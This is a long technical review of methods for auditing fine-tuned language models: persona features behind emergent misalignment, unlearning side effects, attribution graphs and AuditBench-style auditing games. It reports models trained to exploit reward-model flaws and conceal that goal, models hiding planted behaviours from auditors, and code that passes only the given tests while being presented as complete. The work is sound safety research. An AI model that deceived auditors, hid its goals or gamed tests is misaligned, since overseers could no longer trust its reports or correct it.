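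Wang and colleagues called the strongest of the ten features "toxic persona". In pretraining text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it was active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers. Many of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. The team suggests that the model learns many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters likely to give them, along with those characters' other habits.

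Steering in both directions is much better evidence than a list of features that changed, but it doesn't show that the toxic persona is the whole mechanism. Amplifying the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviours in any fine-tuned model.

The same result has appeared in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.5% for copies trained on good advice in the same subjects. Amplifying one jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B, without any harmful fine-tuning, made 62% of its answers misaligned.

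Vetter and colleagues also ran a control that auditors should copy. In three of the models, they steered with 50 features picked at random from the 200 that had changed most. Each feature's highest misalignment rate averaged at most 0.2%, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen by their labels. Labels therefore helped choose what to test, but only about one in five of the chosen features caused misalignment. How much a feature had changed didn't predict how strongly it would steer the model, so an audit that lists the largest changes first may rank important features low. Some features that caused misalignment when amplified did not remove it when suppressed.

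#### Reversing the effect

Wang and colleagues undid most of the misalignment with very little training. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. (That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned after the same number of steps.

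The second result may reflect suppression more than repair. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But the team already knew what behaviour to look for and had prompts that brought it out. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. They did not test whether someone who didn't know about the misalignment could have picked out these features.

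The type of training data also matters. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, then fine-tuned models on them. This did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. This is somewhat reassuring for a firm training on its own documents, but less so for one training on synthetic conversations.

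### Preference tuning and a small count of features

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to study how SimPO, a form of preference tuning, changed the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The large gains and losses it reports include 152% more instruction following and 69% less hallucination detection.

Their direct comparison of the chat and SimPO versions of Gemma found no features specific to either. They suggest that SimPO mostly adjusts a model within a narrow range of behaviour. Alternatively, the BatchTopK crosscoder may have missed small changes, as this type tends to. They then compared each version with the original pretrained Gemma and found 113 features specific to the chat version and 92 to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described each feature from the documents that activated it most, and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories in seven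 classes.

The reported gains and losses are changes in each category's share of these features. The published shares correspond to whole numbers of features if the totals are 112 and 89, slightly below the totals the paper gives. On that basis, the counts are:

| Class | Features, chat version | Features, SimPO version | Reported change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
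| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Format and structure control | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
| User interaction management | 16 | 11 | −13.5% |
| Specialised capabilities | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

The 33% gain in safety reflects a difference of one feature and a smaller total. The largest percentage changes come from even smaller counts, with instruction following going from two features to four and hallucination detection from four to one. If the features were independent draws, every difference in the table would be smaller than one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The percentages are therefore compatible with no real change in the mix of features.

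Counting features also doesn't measure ability. One strong feature could affect the model's behaviour more than four weak ones, and a crosscoder may split the same concept into two features in one training run and four in another. Boughorbel and colleagues did not test whether the SimPO model hallucinated more. They interpreted the fall in specialised capabilities as a decline in code and mathematics, though none of their 30 categories is for mathematics.

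The available scores give that reading little support. On LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, the SimPO version's coding rating rose by 6 points after a correction for style, and its mathematics rating fell by 12. *SimPO* (2024) reports that the model's scores hardly changed on standard tests of mathematics (87.4 to 88.0) and general knowledge (72.7 to 72.2). Preference tuning may well trade some abilities for others, but this study is weak evidence that it does. Boughorbel and colleagues themselves say that their method can't establish a causal link between the features and performance.

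### Side effects of removing knowledge

Developers sometimes train a model to forget something dangerous, which is called unlearning. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, made three models unlearn hazardous biology and then tested them on 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Llama 3 8B's score in professional medicine fell from 75% to 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. Its virology score fell from 52% to 28%, and even professional law fell from 49% to 42%. In Zephyr 7B, computer security fell from 65% to 44%.

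An ordinary benchmark is enough to show these side effects. MNEME, the team's tool, tries to predict them without the benchmark or the fine-tuning data. It trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on general text, finds features that became stronger or weaker, and has a language model label them and sort them into subjects. The paper reports accuracies of 92% to 98% for unlearning, against 47% for random guessing. (For Zephyr the text gives 98% and the chart 88%.)

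But this "accuracy" has an unusual definition:

accuracy = degraded subjects that MNEME flagged / all degraded subjects

This quantity is normally called recall, and it does not penalize false alarms. A tool that flagged all 57 subjects would score 100%. Random guessing scored about 47% because it flagged about half of them. Some subjects may also be listed as degraded because of noise, since the tenth-largest drop in Zephyr was less than three percentage points.

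The team also tested MNEME on harmful fine-tuning. In a model with emergent misalignment, it identified 68% of the relevant behaviours according to the paper's results, although the introduction gives 50%. GPT-4o found 28% by guessing from a description of the training, without examining the model. MNEME had no such advantage when the training was meant to be harmless. After Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers, MNEME scored 93% and GPT-4o's guesses scored 94%. This test is the closest to what most businesses do, and the crosscoder gave no measurable improvement over guessing. Kassem, Shi and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

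### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's activations even on text unrelated to what it was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as giving risky financial advice. Without using an SAE, they ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts, computed the difference between their activations at the middle layer, and averaged the differences across texts for each of the first five tokens.

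Averaging works because it cancels whatever depends on the particular text. Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant vector b to every activation, plus an amount e that varies from text to text:

x′ − x = b + e

If e averages zero and is independent between texts, averaging over 10,000 texts makes it about 100 times smaller and barely changes b. To put the average into words, the researchers used Patchscope, a method that inserts it into a prompt and records which tokens the model predicts. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers added the average to the model's activations as it wrote about unrelated topics, the text resembled the fine-tuning data.

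An AI agent could usually work out the purpose of the training from these clues. With five questions to the models, it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the clues did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. Specific details were harder to identify, and the agent with the clues scored at least four out of five for only 30% of the models.

The traces appear to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards baking. Removing the constant difference made the models worse at predicting their training data. Two of the three models tested this way also got better at predicting ordinary text.

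Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removes the traces. Adding 4,000 pretraining texts to 40,000 fine-tuning examples weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded two out of five in any setting. Sometimes the model also learned less from the fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces with the smallest amount of added text, but it also learned the false facts less well.

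This is a problem for much of the evidence on auditing tools, because models with planted behaviours may be unusually easy to audit. Kassem and colleagues, for example, tested Delta-Crosscoder on the same four families of planted behaviour. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat tuning, and weaker traces in image-and-text models adapted to a specialist field. Their method could also miss a change that depends on a trigger, because random web text would rarely contain the trigger. A firm that finds no trace therefore can't conclude that its fine-tuning changed little.

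### Does fine-tuning build new mechanisms?

Earlier research suggested that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has. Jain and colleagues (2023) studied models trained on artificial tasks with known procedures, and Minder and colleagues cite this work as evidence that fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing abilities. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, or keeping track of what a text has said about each person or object. Minder and colleagues cite that study as evidence that fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits, which are groups of model components that work together on a task.

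The persona results fit the view that fine-tuning strengthens existing features rather than creating new ones, but the method was biased towards that result. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on pretraining text, so its dictionary was unlikely to contain features that only fine-tuning had created. Ranking the SAE's features could show that existing ones became stronger, but it could not rule out new ones.

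Their reinforcement-learning experiment avoids that problem. They rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so the researchers think the training probably drew on something already present in the model.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) intervened during training to test whether fine-tuning reuses representations the model already has. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and took the main directions in which the activations differed. The directions for four unrelated subjects overlapped strongly. After normal fine-tuning on harmful data, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf blocked the shared directions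 throughout training, none were, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

The second experiment is good evidence that the original model already contained directions capable of producing this behaviour. The first is harder to interpret, because blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. That alone may explain why it avoided broad misalignment. The study covers one model that had already been through chat training, so it can't show whether pretraining or chat training created the directions.

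Longer and broader training may create more new features. Comparisons of pretrained and chat models find features that seem specific to the chat version, as the previous section described. Boughorbel and colleagues found about a hundred such features in Gemma, but none when they compared the chat version directly with its SimPO successor. Possibly, months of general chat training added features, while a short round of preference tuning mostly adjusted existing ones. But the crosscoder's weakness with small changes could produce the same pattern.

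A fine-tuned model can also combine old features in a new way. A model trained to write insecure code when the year is 2024 could probably recognise years and write insecure code before that training. The training linked the two abilities. An auditor looking for new features might find none, even though the model had acquired a new and dangerous behaviour. To find the link, the auditor would have to trace how one feature influences another.

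### What about ordinary business fine-tunes?

The good-advice models trained by Vetter and colleagues come closest to a legal or medical fine-tune that a firm might want. However, the study shows little about what the good advice changed, because the researchers used these models as a baseline, subtracting their feature activations from those of the harmful models to cancel the effects of training on law or medicine. A firm would want to compare the good-advice model with the original, which the researchers did not do. Chopra did make that comparison for several harmless tasks, but the results had the weaknesses described earlier.

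There is one result on a commercial model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview, using an SAE-based method and a language model without an SAE. Both methods detected that the preview used more tables, and a direct count found them in 13.9% of its responses, compared with 0.7% for the stable release. The SAE-based method also detected an increase in mathematical notation, which the count confirmed as a rise from 5.2% to 11.1%. These changes were undocumented and might matter to a customer, particularly one whose software has to process the responses. However, the comparison was between two releases and doesn't show what kind of training caused the changes.

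None of these studies provides a complete list of what fine-tuning changed in a commercial model, and such a list seems far off. In the models that Vetter and colleagues studied, between 7% and 27% of SAE features changed their average activation at least slightly. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, that would be roughly 9,000 to 35,000. The researchers classified the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases, and most of those had no apparent connection with misalignment. They measured the changes on only 44 prompts, chosen to bring out one kind of bad behaviour, so they might have missed a change in how the model handles refunds, for example.

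## How is a circuit report made, and what does it leave out?

A circuit report describes how a model arrived at one output, from the tokens of the prompt through intermediate features to the next token. Auditors need this kind of description when fine-tuning has linked two abilities the model already had, because a list of changed features may not reveal the link. The report is based on an attribution graph, a diagram of estimated influences. Researchers compute the graph on a modified copy of the model, discard most of the graph and label the rest, and each step leaves something out.

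### From a prompt to a graph

The standard method comes from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended a procedure from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). It uses transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, so each feature has one direction that it reads and another that it writes. The method has four steps:

1. Replace every MLP with a transcoder. In an ordinary transcoder, a feature contributes to the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), it can contribute to its own layer and all later ones, which shortens the paths in the graph.
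2. At each layer and token, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as a fixed error term.
3. Hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values for this prompt. Do the same for the model's rescaling factors.
4. Choose an output token, and calculate the direct influence of every token, feature and error term on each later feature and on the output.

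With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct influence of feature s on feature t is a simple product:

influence of s on t = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the strength of feature s, and w(s→t) measures how much of what s writes reaches the direction that t reads. The influences on a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied. Since a prompt can activate very many features, researchers often leave out the weak ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) kept the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

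### A graph with four sources of influence

Suppose a customer falsely says that an agent promised a refund, and the fine-tuned customer-service model begins its answer with "Yes". Feature A is labeled "mentions a promise", and feature B, several layers later, "agreeing with the user". An error node lies between them. The token and the error node each count as having a strength of 1.

| From | To | Strength × weight | Influence |
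|---|---|---|---|
| Token "promised" | A | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| A | B | 2 × 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Error node | B | 1 × 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A | Output "Yes" | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| B | Output "Yes" | 2 × 1.5 | 3 |
| Error node | Output "Yes" | 1 × 1 | 1 |

Features A and B each have a strength of 2, and the score for "Yes" is 5. According to the graph, removing A would lower that score by 2.8. The score would lose A's direct contribution of 1, and B's strength would fall by 1.2, which would lower the score by another 1.8.

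The error node is constant in the graph, but the activity it represents may depend on A in the real model. If removing A also halved the error node's contributions, the score would fall by 3.9. The graph would then understate A's effect by more than a quarter, even though it reproduces the model's output exactly.

### How much of the graph is error?

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of interpretable features. Both begin by dividing each influence on a node by the total influence on that node, ignoring signs. In the example, "Yes" receives 60% of its influence from B, 20% from A and 20% from the error node. B receives 60% from A and 40% from the error node.

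The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. Here it is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from sources other than error nodes, weighted by how much each node influences the output. The shares are 0.8 for "Yes", 0.6 for B and 1 for A, and their weights are 1, 0.6 and 0.56, so the completeness score is about 0.80.

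Published graphs show a similar gap. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports completeness scores of 0.89 and 0.90 for two kinds of CLT, but replacement scores of 0.58 and 0.62. A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% completeness for a graph in which about 40% of the influence comes from error nodes. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' CLT had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for ordinary transcoders.

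These scores may also overstate how well the method works, because researchers tend to test it on easy examples. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used prompts of 8 to 20 tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct. An auditor is more likely to examine a long conversation that ended in a wrong answer.

### From thousands of nodes to a few boxes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune it, by default keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. The completeness score falls as they remove more nodes, because anything removed then counts as error. For one prompt about an acronym, the results were:

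| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group the remaining features by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers combined them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. This was sensible, but it depended on already having an idea of the mechanism. The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams account for, since the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as "this is a maths problem".

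A circuit report can therefore blur three different objects:

- The original model is the one the customer uses, and the one the audit is about.
- The replacement model has transcoders instead of MLPs. Without error terms, the largest CLT for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. With error terms and fixed attention it always matches on the chosen prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way.
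- The drawing is a pruned, grouped and labelled selection from the replacement model's graph. A completeness score for the full graph doesn't apply to it.

### Testing the story in the original model

Researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

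The swap is strong evidence because it predicted a specific new answer. Other tests are easier to pass. For example, if attention is fixed and feature B reads the direction that feature A writes, suppressing A will almost inevitably weaken B. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard effects further along the path as the real test. They usually reported the range of layers where an intervention worked best, and often had to push features below zero to change the output noticeably.

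Their broader checks gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. But when the team made the same small change in the original and replacement models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) and diverged considerably over further layers, which is a reason to trust long paths in the graph less than short ones.

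### What the graph cannot show

Fixing the attention patterns hides why the model took information from one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They could trace the answer "B" in the graph to features active on option B, but the graph did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The team found many prompts for which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

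Suppose the customer-service model's prompt includes the refund policy, and fine-tuning has made the model pay less attention to it. The graph for "Yes" would be built with the new attention pattern held fixed, so it wouldn't show what caused that pattern. The usual interventions wouldn't show the cause either if they also held attention fixed.

A standard graph also leaves out inactive features. Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining a made-up answer may require knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Comparing a prompt about a real person with one about an invented person can reveal the missing features.

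Most of the nodes in a circuit report can be error nodes when the text is unusual. In one test, a user typed in scrambled capitals to ask for malware, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. This matters for audits because hidden triggers may also be unusual text.

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimated in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on their own model. Their published examples come from those successes. It would be risky to assume that a commercial auditor does better.

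### Why one prompt isn't enough

A graph explains one token in one context. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during" and found no feature active in all of them, even though each prompt's graph might have contained a box labelled "say 'during'". Lindsey and colleagues studied rhyming poems and found features for planned rhymes in only about half of them.

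To make a claim about general behaviour, an auditor can use the graph to predict what the model will do on other prompts. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a maths problem that was too hard for Claude, in which the user suggested an answer. The graph indicated that Claude had worked backwards from the suggestion. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently led to the new one. On an easier problem, where the graph showed a real calculation, Claude gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

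An older method, sparse feature circuits, describes a task instead of a single prompt. Marks and colleagues (2024) inserted SAEs into a model and used a linear approximation to estimate, all at once, how much each feature affected a measure of performance, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then kept the features and connections with the largest effects. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), about 100 features explained most of the behaviour on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and recovered only about a fifth of the behaviour (a faithfulness score of 0.21).

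Marks and colleagues also used the method to remove an unintended cue from a classifier. They trained it to distinguish nurses from professors, using biographies in which all the nurses were women and all the professors were men, so it learned to rely on gender. The researchers examined the features in its circuit, judged which concerned gender, and ablated them. The classifier then relied much less on gender and was more accurate on balanced biographies. This is close to what a customer might want from an audit, because the researchers identified a specific fault and fixed it. The test on balanced biographies is evidence that the repair worked, whether or not the circuit was complete.

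### Software and automatic grouping

Auditors can now make these graphs without writing the code from scratch. Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library developed by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. Given a model with trained transcoders, it computes a graph, displays it in a browser and lets users test the graph by changing features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for CLTs and attribution graphs. Goodfire has tried circuit tracing on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood. Such tests are useful because researchers can check the graph against a known answer, which auditors rarely have for a customer's model. Neuronpedia hosts a joint review of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

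Grouping features still takes the most human work, and several teams have tried to automate it. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) describes three approaches. One gives existing feature labels to a language model and asks it to form the groups, so any errors in the labels carry over. ADAG groups components by the input tokens that influence them and the outputs they affect, then has a language model write the labels. Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules to group features that respond similarly to a set of test prompts. The rules make the grouping repeatable, but someone still has to choose the prompts.

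### Graphs of fine-tuned models

A firm could train new transcoders on its fine-tuned model, reuse those made for the base model, or train small ones on the difference between the two models. Researchers have tried all three, though not on an ordinary business fine-tune.

#### Training new transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on a model that other researchers had given the goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, which grade responses during reinforcement learning. One such flaw was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. A feature representing these flaws was active in all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as chats, but in only one without that format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

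The graphs also helped distinguish this goal from a simpler habit. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, it relied mainly on ordinary recipe features and less on the features for the flaws. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training had given the model a direct preference for chocolate, but confirming this would require comparing the model with its earlier version. The team knew about the planted goal in advance, so the study doesn't show that the graphs would have uncovered it without that knowledge.

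Training new CLTs takes much more computing power than training the single-layer SAEs described in earlier sections. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for the 9B version with a larger dictionary. The features of the two CLTs also wouldn't match up, as with separately trained SAEs, so the firm couldn't simply subtract one graph from the other.

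#### Reusing the base model's transcoders

Friedman and Song edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, while keeping the model's CLT fixed, and compared graphs from before and after. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, but completeness by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. A base-model transcoder can therefore pass a general check but fail on the behaviour that changed. With ten edited facts, the replacement score on edited prompts fell further, from 0.47 to 0.36.

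Comparing the graphs directly also produced far too many changes. After a single edit, 94% of the nodes in the new graph counted as new. Friedman and Song then used prompts about unedited facts as a baseline and kept only nodes whose strength changed more than nearly all nodes did on those prompts, which left 14%. For Rome, the highest-ranked new features included ones for Roman history and mythology. But another high-ranking feature appeared in 12 of 25 mostly unrelated edits, so it probably reflected the editing method rather than any fact.

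Interventions in the unedited model supported part of the result. Activating the top 5% of new features raised the edited answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. Choosing the most influential features worked about as well for suppressing the old answer.

Comparing individual connections was less successful. A score based only on changes in connections did no better than random selection at finding features that mattered. Part of the difficulty is that the influence of feature A on feature B is the strength of A multiplied by the weight of the connection. If the influence rises from 1.2 to 1.8, the strength may have gone from 2 to 3, or the weight from 0.6 to 0.9. With the base model's transcoders held fixed, the directions that features read and write can't change, so the weights can change only through attention and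 rescaling. Any direct change to an MLP goes into the error nodes, and an auditor who ignored them could miss the part of the model that fine-tuning had altered.

#### Modelling the difference

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by keeping the base model's MLPs and training small transcoders to predict what fine-tuning added to the MLPs' outputs. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained to reason at length. An LLM classified only 8.6% of the sampled transcoder features as directly related to reasoning, and far more as related to general language or technical subjects.

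The team used attribution graphs to study why the reasoning model writes words such as "wait". They traced these words to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features from the adapters shortened responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four tests. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened responses but slightly reduced accuracy. This is the best evidence so far that graphs can help explain an effect of fine-tuning, because the result held in the reasoning model itself and applied to whole responses.

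The adapters capture only changes to the MLPs. Hu and colleagues built a hybrid from the base model's MLPs and the reasoning model's attention and other parts. The hybrid's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens, compared with 39.2% for the base model, so the changes outside the MLPs had some effect that the adapters don't explain. If a firm used LoRA to train only the attention matrices, the adapters would have no MLP change to learn.

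No public study appears to have compared attribution graphs from before and after an ordinary business fine-tune and tested the differences in both models. Such a study would also need a harmlessly fine-tuned control model to show which changes in the graph almost any further training would cause.

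## Do these audits find real problems, and do simpler methods find them too?

Auditors have found hidden behaviours in models that researchers built as tests, but SAEs have rarely been the reason they succeeded. In the largest of these tests, an AI agent with SAE features did little better than one that could only chat with the models, while better prompting methods helped the agent a lot. Ordinary probes have also recognised known concepts better than probes built from SAE features. The stronger argument for SAEs is that they might reveal problems nobody has thought to look for, but there is little evidence for that either.

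### Auditing games

Researchers can only score an audit if they already know what is wrong with the model. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and teams who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, using the model from the previous section whose goal was to exploit flaws in reward models. They had also trained the model to conceal this goal. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

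The game is good evidence that people can find a deliberately hidden goal. But the number of successful teams is weak evidence of how useful SAEs are, because a team with several tools may succeed without needing all of them. Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, since a team that knows the answer can't play again.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the same audit many times. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. There are four versions for each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

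The versions differ in how the team trained the model to show the behaviour and to conceal it. The team trained half the models on 3,000 chats that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary chats, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. To teach concealment, the team got the models to confess, rewrote the confessions so that they revealed nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half the models, the team used a method called KTO, which also made the original confessions less likely.

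The auditor was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and change that model's system prompt, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it named ten behaviours the audited model might have, and the audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

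| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with many generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated inputs | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only the model's text inputs and outputs, not its internals. Text completion has the model continue a piece of raw text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. Each can bypass the responses the model has learned to give as an assistant. The tools helped only when a second language model wrote a varied set of inputs and gave the agent all the results.

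The SAE tool used the dictionary that Goodfire released for Llama 3.3 70B. It ran 50 general prompts through the audited model and listed the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. The tool gave little benefit on any type of model. As a group, the five tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents without KTO. On models with KTO, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

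This is a fair test of searching a feature database for something suspicious, but a poor test of model diffing. The SAE tool listed the features that were strong in the audited model, not those that fine-tuning had strengthened, so features related to the hidden behaviour were ranked against features for everything else the model was doing. The general prompts may also have failed to trigger behaviours that appear only in particular situations. An agent with a difference SAE or a crosscoder might have done better.

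Text completion's overall success rate of 58% hides a large difference between models. It succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models that had learned from documents, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models that had learned from chats. This is probably because text completion puts a model back into the format of its training documents. For a firm that fine-tunes on customer-service transcripts, the success rate would be closer to 31%. The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from chats and then been trained with KTO. On these, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

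AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. Every model had a hidden behaviour, the agent was told to find it, and nine of its ten guesses could be wrong without penalty. An audit customer doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and would have to investigate each wrong guess.

#### From evidence to a finding

In one case, the SAE clearly helped. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But other tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Prefilling and text completion with generated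 inputs led to 15 successes each.

In another case, the agent missed a behaviour despite a strong clue from the SAE. The audited model wrote code that worked only for the test cases provided and presented it as a complete solution. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces relevant evidence and does well when tested by itself, but doesn't make the whole audit more successful. The agent also ignored some useful tools. In two-thirds of the audits where it had to write its own inputs for the text-completion tool, it never used it. Some tools misled the agent. For example, steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

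A more capable agent or an experienced person might learn more from the same SAE evidence. Still, reports that an SAE "surfaced" a relevant feature are weaker evidence than they sound, especially if the person reading the features already knew the answer.

An SAE's usefulness is harder to judge when a laboratory uses it to test its own model before release, because no one has a complete list of the model's faults. If a feature leads the laboratory to a fault and further tests confirm it, the finding is real, but the laboratory can't count the faults it missed. To learn whether the SAE was necessary, the laboratory would need a second team to examine the same model without one.

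### Comparing only the outputs

A firm can also compare two models using only their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested two ways to do this on answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives shorter answers". In the other, a separate reader model processes both sets of answers, and an SAE attached to it finds features that are active more often on one set.

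The SAE in this study analyses text, not the audited models' activations. The comparison therefore shows how much auditors can learn without looking inside those models, but not whether looking inside would have helped.

The researchers tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, using two measures:

frequency = prompts where the difference appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it appears in the predicted direction / prompts where it appears

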